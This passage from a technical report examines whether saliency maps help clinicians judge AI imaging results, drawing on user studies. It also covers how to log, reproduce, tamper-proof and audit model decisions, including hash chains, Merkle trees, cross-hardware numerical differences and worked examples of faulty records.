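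Maps show locations, so they can help when people need to know where to look. One type of map helped experienced chess players choose their moves, although two other types made them play worse. Maps have also helped people learn to distinguish similar categories: in the studies Müller cites, participants who saw maps as feedback during training did better in a later test. A hospital might therefore find maps more useful for teaching junior radiologists than for daily work, though it would have to test this.

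*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit for a medical decision, but all the advice in that study was correct. When all the advice is correct, anything that persuades people to follow it will improve their accuracy, even if it would also persuade them to follow wrong advice.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, look at the chest X-rays, and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

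Each clinician was asked to assess two patients without help, three with predictions from a normal model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps with the predictions. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0% that clinicians achieved without help.

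| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by about 2 points, but this could be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit either.

The heatmaps showed signs of the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Similarly, a faithful map might highlight the metal letter. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. They can't tell from a bright area over a bone that the model has estimated the patient's age and based its prediction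 on that.

Another experiment, carried out in 2022, compared two types of explanation. It gave eight chest X-rays to each of 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists. The physicians looked at each X-ray before seeing advice from a supposed AI tool, which was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. One group saw a box around the region that supported the advice. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the tool had found it similar to the X-ray they were reading.

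| | Box | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses after correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses after wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The box had a clear advantage when the advice was correct. After wrong advice, the difference was small and may be due to chance, and both groups missed the right diagnosis about three times out of four. In one case, the patient had a broken rib but the suggested diagnosis was a lung nodule. Only 6 of the 27 physicians who saw a box and 2 of the 31 who saw a typical X-ray made the right diagnosis. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether either type of explanation was better than none.

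The advantage of boxes seems to conflict with Ud Din and colleagues' finding that similar cases do well. One possible reason is that these boxes were unusually good, since three expert radiologists prepared them by hand and no real model was involved.

The results are also relevant to detectors, because detectors output boxes. Lago and colleagues cite another study, on lung cancer in chest X-rays, in which readers did worse when they saw deliberately wrong computer marks. So a wrong box can do harm even without a saliency map. Neither experiment tested a saliency map for a single box, such as the maps D-RISE produces, so they don't show whether such a map would help a radiologist reject a wrong box.

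### Why explanations can increase agreement with wrong advice

People tend to assume a model is right if its map highlights a sensible area. Müller cites several studies in which maps made people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate. In *HIVE*, a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues, maps led people to accept wrong predictions. Even medical experts have diagnosed disease in normal images after seeing a map.

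A map that highlights a plausible spot is weak evidence that a result is right if maps for right and wrong results look alike. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the X-ray tool gives 1,000 results and 900 are right. The map highlights a plausible spot for 90% of the right results and 80% of the wrong ones.

| Map | Right results | Wrong results | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 810 | 80 | 91% |
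| Implausible | 90 | 20 | 82% |

A plausible map should raise the radiologist's trust in a result only from 90% to 91%. If she treats a plausible map as confirmation and doesn't check the result, she will miss 80 of the 100 errors. Rejecting every result with an implausible map isn't a good rule either, because she would reject 90 correct results to catch 20 wrong ones.

People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the advice. In the experiment with 220 physicians, those who saw boxes accepted the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "reliance without verification". It saves time and improves accuracy when the advice is right, which may explain some of the box's advantage, but it also makes wrong advice more dangerous.

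A map is more likely to sway people who can't easily judge the image themselves. Müller suggests that maps push people towards the model's answer when they don't recognise the objects in the picture. A specialist who can check the X-ray directly has other evidence, as did the staff who cancelled the Kenwood alert.

### Predicting what the model will do

If people understand a model, they should be able to predict what it will do with a new image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. The participants had to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they first studied 12 similar examples with the network's results:

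- six in which it had correctly found the animal
- three in which it had missed the animal
- three in which it had reported an animal that wasn't there

Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples, but not for the new photograph. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces the network's output back through its layers to the pixels. Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without, a gain of less than one correct answer over 14 photographs. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

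The participants found the network's mistakes particularly hard to predict. Across all groups, their accuracy was:

| What the network did | Correct predictions by participants |
|---|---|
| Found an animal that was there | 79.4% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 46.9% |
| Missed an animal that was there | 36.7% |

Even with maps, people correctly predicted only 49.2% of the network's false reports and 43.8% of its misses, while guessing would give 50%. They predicted that the network would be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare types of result. It included no photographs in which the network correctly reported no animal, and the order of the tasks was not fully balanced.

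The maps did change what people noticed. Of the features that participants with maps listed as important to the network, 84% were ones a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% for participants without maps. Those without maps more often mentioned general properties such as colour and background. A map can't easily show that an image is too dark or has too little contrast, so it may draw attention away from such causes. The maps also showed very little when the network had missed an animal, because there was hardly any evidence to highlight.

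In 2022, Colin and colleagues ran three experiments in which participants predicted a model's label. Müller uses them to show how much the details matter. Maps helped participants when the model relied on a misleading cue and when they had to learn how it distinguished two similar types of leaf, but not when the model kept confusing two similar species of fox. Müller thinks the maps didn't help with the foxes because those for right and wrong labels looked almost the same.

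### Finding a fault in the model

The most consistent evidence in favour of maps comes from people looking for faults. Müller cites experiments in which maps made participants more likely to notice that a model relied on a false cue. In interviews, professional developers said maps helped them form and test ideas about what a model was using. They could also find faults in a model that gave the right answers, such as a tool that labels an X-ray correctly because of the metal letter.

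The maps in Adebayo and colleagues' study made participants more cautious about false cues, but were less useful when the fault came from wrong training labels, reset weights or unfamiliar images. In those cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and judge the model by the labels it predicted.

Developers can also misread maps. Some stopped searching after a few examples seemed to confirm their first idea. Others assumed a feature mattered in images the model had labelled correctly but not in those it had labelled wrongly. In one experiment, maps helped people recognise that a model was using a false cue, but were less useful for establishing that a model was not using one.

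Maps therefore seem to help with different cases depending on the task. In tasks about the model, Müller found that they helped mainly when the prediction was wrong, but in tasks about the image they helped only when it was right. A likely reason is that a developer often knows which predictions are wrong and uses the map to find the cause, while a radiologist has to work out whether the prediction is wrong.

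### Showing a confidence value

A calibrated confidence value could help a radiologist decide which results to check more carefully, but there is little evidence on how people use such values. Alqaraawi and colleagues showed half of their participants the network's scores for the example images. Seeing the scores had no significant effect on how well participants predicted the network's results, whether or not they also saw saliency maps.

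In the experiment with 220 physicians, each piece of advice came with a confidence value between 65% and 94%. These values did not significantly change how useful physicians found the advice or how sure they were of their own diagnoses. But when the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than with typical X-rays only if the stated confidence was low, while other physicians did so only if it was high.

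This result is hard to apply to a calibrated tool. The confidence values were random, so a higher value didn't mean the advice was more likely to be right. The boxes were also more precise when the stated confidence was high, so the effect of the number can't be separated from the effect of a better box.

A map can weaken the effect of a model's confidence on whether people agree with it. Müller describes a 2023 study by Cau and colleagues in which maps made people agree more with a model's uncertain predictions and less with its confident ones. A supplier should therefore test the confidence number and the map together, because adding a map may make the number less effective.

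### A trial in the hospital

A hospital that wants to know whether maps help its own radiologists can run a trial. The task should be their normal one, deciding whether an X-ray shows a nodule, and the trial needs at least two conditions:

- **Without a map:** the X-ray, the tool's label and box, and the calibrated confidence values
- **With a map:** the same information and the saliency map

The two conditions then differ only in the map. A third condition, with the X-ray alone, would also show whether the tool helps at all. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment with this structure, although the advice came from language models. It randomly assigned 24 physicians to no advice, 24 to standard advice, 30 to advice with one type of explanation, and 23 to advice with another type.

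The trial must include both false alarms and missed nodules. These should be real errors from the version in use, shown with their original maps. Where possible, later scans or biopsies should supply the correct answers. If a third of the results are wrong, each radiologist will see enough errors for a useful measurement. Radiologists should know that the tool makes mistakes, but not how many are in the trial. Even so, they may become more suspicious than in daily work.

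The main measure could be the share of wrong results that radiologists reject. Suppose they reject 50% without a map, and the hospital considers an increase to 60% worthwhile (all numbers here are invented). For two separate groups, the number of decisions about wrong results needed in each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.60. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, with a 5% risk of finding one when none exists. The result is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 decisions per group.

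This would be enough if every decision came from a different radiologist. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, because some radiologists trust the tool more than others. If each judges 20 wrong results and the correlation between her decisions is 0.05, the number has to be multiplied by:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

Each group then needs about 751 decisions, which takes 38 radiologists, or 76 across both groups. With a third of the results wrong, each radiologist would read 60 X-rays.

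Few hospitals have 76 radiologists, but they can use fewer if each works under both conditions. She reads 60 X-rays with maps and 60 different ones without. Half of the radiologists start with maps, and each X-ray appears equally often in both conditions. The calculation then uses the difference between each radiologist's two rejection rates. Chance contributes 0.25/20 + 0.24/20 = 0.0245 to the variance of this difference. If the true effect of maps also varies between radiologists, with a standard deviation of 0.05, this adds 0.0025:

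number of radiologists = 7.84 × 0.027 / 0.10² = 21.2

The hospital would need 22 radiologists, or about 25 to allow for the small sample and dropouts. It should select the tool's errors from a large collection, because 40 particular errors may not be typical. Detecting an increase of only 5 points would take roughly four times as many radiologists, so several hospitals might have to work together.

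The hospital should also measure how often radiologists accept correct results, since a map that made them reject every result would score perfectly on the main measure. It should measure reading time too, because Lago and colleagues cite an elaborate type of explanation that took people 140% longer to use than ordinary heatmaps.

The last step is to weight the results by how often the tool is wrong in daily work. Suppose that with the map, users reject 10 percentage points more of the wrong results but accept 2 points fewer of the correct ones. If 30% of the tool's results are wrong, the share of correct decisions rises by 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 points. If only 10% are wrong, it falls by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 points. The hospital may still prefer the map if the extra rejections are mostly of results that missed a nodule, because overlooking a cancer usually does more harm than ordering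 an unnecessary scan.

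## Storing the record and checking it later

A camera that runs all day produces far more decisions than an X-ray department. At 10 frames a second it records 864,000 frames a day, and with five detections per frame the detector outputs 4.32 million boxes a day. Storing each box's label, position, scores and identifiers in 500 bytes takes about 2 GB a day. A saliency map of 224 by 224 pixels, at one byte per pixel, adds about 50 KB per box, or 217 GB a day. The operator has to decide which explanations to store and which to recompute when someone asks for them.

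### Storing explanations or recomputing them

For Grad-CAM, the operator can reduce the 217 GB by storing the coarse grid instead of the enlarged map. A grid of 14 by 14 cells with 4 bytes each takes 784 bytes per box, or 3.4 GB a day. The grid also keeps the original values, whereas a map with one byte per pixel rounds them to 256 levels. This doesn't work for fine-grained maps, such as those from integrated gradients.

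Computing time can be a tighter limit than storage. D-RISE takes about 100 seconds per frame, so explaining every frame from one camera would require 1,000 processors running continuously. ODAM takes 2 milliseconds per box and would need 2.4 hours of computing per day for the same footage.

Recomputing explanations on demand avoids this overhead, but it requires the operator to keep the images. At 100 KB per frame, they take up 86 GB a day. A reasonable compromise is to keep the image and explanation for every alert, every result that a person changed and a random sample of the other frames, and to keep only the 500-byte records for the rest. The random sample is needed because a missed object raises no alert. Sampling one frame in 1,000 would give 864 frames a day.

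Storage is easier for the X-ray tool. If the hospital takes 200 X-rays a day and stores two maps for each, the maps take up 20 MB daily. A stored map also preserves what the radiologist had on her screen, which a recomputed map may not match.

### What a rerun needs

To reproduce the 0.93, a reviewer needs the original image, the model's files and the software that ran them. The model identifier lets her confirm that she has the right files, but she can't recreate them from it, so the supplier has to archive them. *Quantized Edge Inference of a Self-Supervised SAR-Optical Encoder on Commodity x86 Hardware* (2026) describes a working satellite-image system in which a program records the hash of every model file and checks the files against those hashes before each run. The developers also had to keep to one release of the software that runs the model, because newer releases no longer worked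 on their older graphics chips, so an archive may need to include the hardware too.

Some checks don't need the model. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* includes stored logits among the materials for a replay. For the X-ray, the logits 3.1 and 0.5 are enough to recalculate the raw and calibrated scores and repeat the comparison with the threshold.

When a reviewer reruns a decision, the image has to reach the network in exactly the same form as before. Programs differ in how they decode and shrink a compressed image, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* that such differences changed the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common classifier, by 1% to 5%. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that differences between training and deployment systems also make object detectors less accurate. It helps to store a hash of the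 prepared image, which is the grid of numbers that the network received. If the original file matches the record but the prepared image doesn't, the reviewer knows that the preparation changed.

For methods that use random masks, such as RISE, the stored seed works only with the same version of the program that turns it into masks. Even then, other settings can matter. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) tested text-to-image models and found that repeating a run exactly gave identical images, but changing the batch size (the number of images processed together) changed the result, even with the same seed. The record should therefore include the batch size.

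### How far outputs differ between machines

*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives an example in which a classifier labels a picture "shirt" with a score of 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. For a borderline picture, the classifier outputs "shirt" with a score of 0.50000011 on the Intel processors but "coat" on the AMD processor.

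Schlögl and colleagues ran the same models on the same inputs on 75 hardware configurations and got up to 26 different outputs. The predicted labels rarely changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the differences. On graphics processors, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs on the same machine. For each convolutional layer, the software timed several calculation methods once each and chose the fastest. A brief delay elsewhere in the computer could change which method it chose, which changed the rounding.

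According to *EigenAI* (2026), the settings for repeatable results in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common software frameworks, cover only some operations. Repeatability also depends on the hardware. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an operation that always gave the same result on NVIDIA hardware but gave three different results in 10,000 runs on AMD hardware.

Since reruns match only within a tolerance, a hash of the output is a poor way to check them. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small classifier on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, and changed only the software component that carries out the calculations. All 1,000 test images kept their labels, but every output hash changed, so comparing hashes would have made good reruns look like failures. In another of their experiments, the software accepted a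 request for one component and then used a different one without warning, so the log has to include the name of the component that actually ran.

Results that agree well on average can still differ in individual cases. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studied models that answer questions about videos. Internal values for single items differed by up to 0.113 between types of graphics processor, but group results differed by only 0.0059. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) reports a similar problem with bounding boxes. When the researchers reran a detector, its overall performance curves agreed closely with the stored results, but only 97.4% of individual detections matched, below the 99% they had required. At that rate, about 112,000 of the camera's 4.32 million daily detections would have no match.

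The researchers traced the mismatches to processing images singly in one run and in batches in the other, and to stored coordinates that were off by half a pixel. Moving box A by half a pixel both horizontally and vertically reduces its IoU with the original to 39.5² / (2 × 1,600 − 39.5²) = 0.95. The record should state whether coordinates refer to the corners or the centres of pixels.

Tiny numerical differences between processors can change which box a detector reports after it removes duplicates. Suppose candidate B had scored 0.88, the same as A. Non-maximum suppression keeps whichever comes first in the list and deletes the other, so one processor may report A and another B. Li (2025), in *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, saw this happen when scores and coordinates differed by no more than 0.00001. Sorting the boxes by score and then by corner coordinates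 before removing duplicates solved the problem.

Li's small study also compared 19 models on different processors and software, and 484 of 672 checks passed. The pass rate was 71.4% at a tolerance of 0.000001 and only 73.8% at 0.001, so most of the failures must have had a larger cause than rounding. Li instead attributes most of them to very strict tolerances.

Large differences also occur in medical imaging. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a scan that a model labelled "abdominal CT" in the usual test set-up and "chest X-ray" when the calculation was split between two graphics processors. The researchers searched for such cases by altering images slightly until only the second set-up gave a wrong answer. With two vision models, they succeeded for 21% to 43% of the images, depending on the set-up. Because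 the images were altered to cause errors, these figures don't measure how often the problem affects ordinary scans.

### Maps can change when the label does not

Quantisation converts a network's weights from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, which makes the network smaller and faster and can also make its results easier to repeat. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's 8-bit classifier gave identical outputs on four small computers with ARM processors, though they explain that outputs can differ on the x86 processors in most PCs.

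However, the 8-bit version needs its own explanations. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, quantised five networks that distinguished pizza from steak or bicycles from motorbikes. The networks mostly kept their accuracy, but their explanation maps changed. The table gives the IoU between the 20% of pixels ranked highest before and after quantisation.

| Network | Grad-CAM | LIME |
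|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| ResNet18 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.47 | 0.14 |

Two random selections of 20% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.11, so LIME's two maps for EfficientNet-B0 had almost nothing in common. The datasets were small, and the figures may not hold for X-rays. Still, a supplier that runs an 8-bit model in the hospital shouldn't recompute that model's maps with the 32-bit original.

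A changed image can have the same effect. In *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, Bertrand and Cardei (2026) used three programs to rebuild 520 images of breast lesions. Two were autoencoders, which compress an image into a code and restore it from that code. The third added noise to the image and then removed the noise. Bertrand and Cardei then ran the same classifiers on the originals and the copies and compared the results.

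The autoencoders' copies looked almost identical to the originals, and the classifiers ranked malignant lesions above benign ones about as well with them. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random malignant case scores higher than a random benign one, changed by at most 0.005. But the saliency maps had a similarity of only 0.59 to 0.76, where 1 means identical. With the third program's copies, the AUC fell by 0.253.

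Bertrand and Cardei conclude that the autoencoders preserved the decision almost perfectly while shifting the evidence for it. This holds for the ranking, but 10% to 16% of the individual benign or malignant labels flipped, depending on the program and the type of lesion. Most flips were in borderline cases, and flips in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. Someone checking one disputed diagnosis could therefore get the opposite label from a copy that looks perfect.

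The study didn't test ordinary compression such as JPEG, which may do less harm. Keeping the exact file the tool received is safest. If a camera sends compressed video to the detector, that video is the original, so storing it unchanged loses nothing, but compressing it again would lose information.

### Making changes visible

A reviewer also has to know that nobody has altered the record since the decision. A hash chain makes alterations visible by calculating each record's hash from its own content and the previous hash:

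hash of record n = H(content of record n, hash of record n − 1)

The principle works with a toy function in place of SHA-256. Starting from 0, the function multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the score in hundredths, and keeps the last two digits. Suppose someone changes the score in record 2 from 0.41 to 0.51, so that a nodule the tool missed appears to have scored above the threshold of 0.50.

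| Record | Original score | Original chain value | Score after the change | Recalculated chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 93 | 0.93 | 93 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 92 | 0.51 | 02 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 11 | 0.67 | 81 |

The change affects record 2 and every record after it. With only 100 possible values, a forger could easily find another change that gives 11 again, but with SHA-256 this is not practical. An administrator who controls the whole log could still recalculate every later hash, so the hospital has to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside its control, such as another hospital or a public log. Anyone can then compare the recalculated chain with the hash the hospital sent.

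Checking one record in a long chain takes many steps and may require access to other patients' records. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For four records with hashes h1 to h4:

- h12 = H(h1, h2)
- h34 = H(h3, h4)
- root = H(h12, h34)

To prove that record 3 belongs to the tree, the hospital gives the reviewer the record, along with h4 and h12. The reviewer hashes the record to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get the root. If this matches the root the hospital published earlier, record 3 is unchanged. The reviewer sees only hashes of the other three records.

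Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels holds 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records. Proving that a record is one of them takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For the camera's 4.32 million daily records, a proof takes 23 hashes.

Neither structure shows whether a record was never logged. To find gaps, a reviewer can compare the number of log entries with the X-ray machine's count of images. Later events, such as a radiologist's rejection, go into new records that refer to the old one. The old record's proof remains valid after the rejection, so the reader still has to look up the current status.

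### Proofs that a model produced the output

Hashes can't show that version 2.3.1 produced the 0.93 score. A reviewer who has the model can rerun it to check, but a supplier may refuse to share the weights. In that case, the supplier can provide a zero-knowledge proof of inference. The supplier first publishes a commitment to the weights, a value that fixes them without revealing them. For each result, it then generates a proof that a model with those weights produces this score for this image. The hospital can check the proof without seeing the weights.

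The main drawback is that generating a proof takes much more computing than running the model. Suppose a proof takes one minute per image. That delay would be acceptable for a disputed X-ray, but the camera's 864,000 frames would need 600 days of computing for each day of recording. These proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the supplier usually has to convert the network first. The converted network is a different model, with its own identifier, tests and maps. If the hospital used the 32-bit version, a proof about the converted one doesn't cover the result the radiologist saw.

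None of these methods proves that a record is true. If a technician assigns the X-ray to the wrong patient before the analysis, the chain preserves the mistake, and the proof shows only that the calculation on another patient's X-ray was correct. A supplier could also prove that its software calculated a Grad-CAM map correctly even if the map highlights cells that lowered the score.

### Privacy, retention and access

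The fields that make a record easy to check also make it sensitive. An X-ray log contains health data, and a street camera's log contains the faces and movements of people who never agreed to be recorded. A map blended with the X-ray also shows the patient's anatomy, so storing the map on its own is safer. If an explanation consists of similar training images, a patient who asks for it could receive other patients' X-rays.

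Replacing a patient number with its hash gives little protection. A ten-digit number has only 10 billion possible values, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match. It is better to use a random identifier and keep the list that links it to the patient elsewhere. The hashes in a Merkle tree have the same weakness if the records are short and predictable. Adding a long random value to each record before hashing it prevents this attack.

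Because the chain reveals every change, the hospital keeps the images and personal details outside it and adds only their hashes, each computed with a random value. When the retention period ends, the hospital deletes the data and the random values. The chain stays intact, but nobody can trace the remaining hashes back to the patient. Nobody can rerun the decision after that either, which is another reason to keep the data for longer than the AI Act's minimum of six months.

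Different readers need different parts of the record. A developer looking for the metal letter needs images and maps, but not names. A patient needs her own result and the doctor's decision. An auditor checking versions often needs only identifiers and hashes. The system should also log who opened which record, since staff may look up people they know.

### What developers log in practice

Few projects seem to log anything close to this. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for privacy, fairness, explanation or security. They classified a sample of 340 lines of code that write to a log:

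| What the line logs | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric, mostly general messages for finding bugs | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 48 | 14.1% |
| Model performance | 17 | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

Explanation libraries appeared in 47 of the projects, but Foalem and colleagues found that developers did not log explanation values such as those from SHAP. They also asked developers whether their logging supported responsible AI, and one of the 12 who replied wrote, "In no way, because the top-down commitment is missing."

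The sample provides little evidence about hospitals, because their suppliers rarely publish their code. The count is also of lines of code rather than log entries, and one line can write millions of entries. But a supplier that builds on open-source tools shouldn't expect them to log explanations by default.

### Reviewing the X-ray record

Suppose a patient complains a year after the invented X-ray, and a reviewer receives the record. She can start with checks that take seconds and run the model only if they pass:

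1. Hash the record, combine it with the hashes in its Merkle proof, and compare the result with the published root. Look up the record's current status.
2. Hash the stored image and compare the result with the record. Check that the examination belongs to this patient.
3. Compare the model identifier of the output with the identifiers listed for the calibrator, the maps and the test evidence. All four should match.
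4. Recalculate the raw score of 0.93 and the calibrated score of 0.81 from the stored logits, and compare the raw score with the threshold of 0.50.
5. Run the archived model on the image. The label should be the same, the raw scores should agree within 0.001, and the new box should have an IoU of at least 0.99 with box A. The hospital should set these limits beforehand, from reruns of cases that nobody disputes.
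6. Recompute the maps with the stored settings. Then cover the highlighted region and check that the score falls as the record states.
7. Read the human action with its time, and check which values and maps the radiologist had on her screen.

For each step, she notes "confirmed", "contradicted" or "could not check". She needs "could not check" because a missing image is not evidence that the score was wrong.

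The next table shows parts of three faulty records, all invented, with identifiers shortened to four characters. Each record passes the check for tampering, and a rerun reproduces each raw score.

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Output | "Nodule present", 0.93 | Box (10,10) to (50,50), 0.88 | "Nodule present", 0.93 |
| Calibrated score | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
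| Calibrator | T = 1.2, for model 3b90 | Isotonic regression, for model 7c1e | T = 1.8, for model 7c1e |
| Map | Label "nodule present" | "Box 1"; highlights the other lung | Label "nodule present" |
| Test evidence | Version 2.3.1, model 7c1e | Version 2.3.1, model 7c1e | Version 2.3.1, model e25d |

**Record 1 has a calibrator from an older version.** The arithmetic is correct, since the logits differ by 2.6, dividing by the temperature of 1.2 gives 2.17, and the sigmoid of 2.17 is 0.90. The error is visible only in the identifier 3b90, which belongs to a temperature the supplier fitted for an earlier model. The right value is 0.81, so about 19 in 100 such results are wrong, not 10. The reviewer adds the corrected value in a new entry and keeps the 0.90, because the radiologist relied on it. The reviewer should also search for other records that combine these two identifiers, as the fault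 probably affects every result since the update.

**Record 2 has a map for the wrong box.** A detector can use evidence outside the box, so the location of the highlighted area alone doesn't prove this. The reviewer finds the tool drew a second box on this X-ray, in the other lung, with a score of 0.76. When she covers the highlighted area, the second box's score falls to 0.20, while the first stays at 0.87. She then recomputes the maps for both boxes, and the stored map matches the one for the second. The likely cause is the label "Box 1", which refers to a position in a list. If the order of the boxes changed between detection and explanation, the software explained whichever box was then first. Storing the target's coordinates with the map would have prevented the mix-up.

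**Record 3 cites a test of another model.** The version number matches, but the identifier doesn't. The reviewer compares the two manifests and finds that the supplier replaced the weights without changing "2.3.1". The 0.93 and the 0.81 can both be kept, because the rerun and the calibrator belong to model 7c1e. The sensitivity of 0.90 in the test report does not apply to that model. If only the threshold had changed, the supplier could have calculated the new sensitivity from the saved test scores. Because the weights changed, it has to run the test again.
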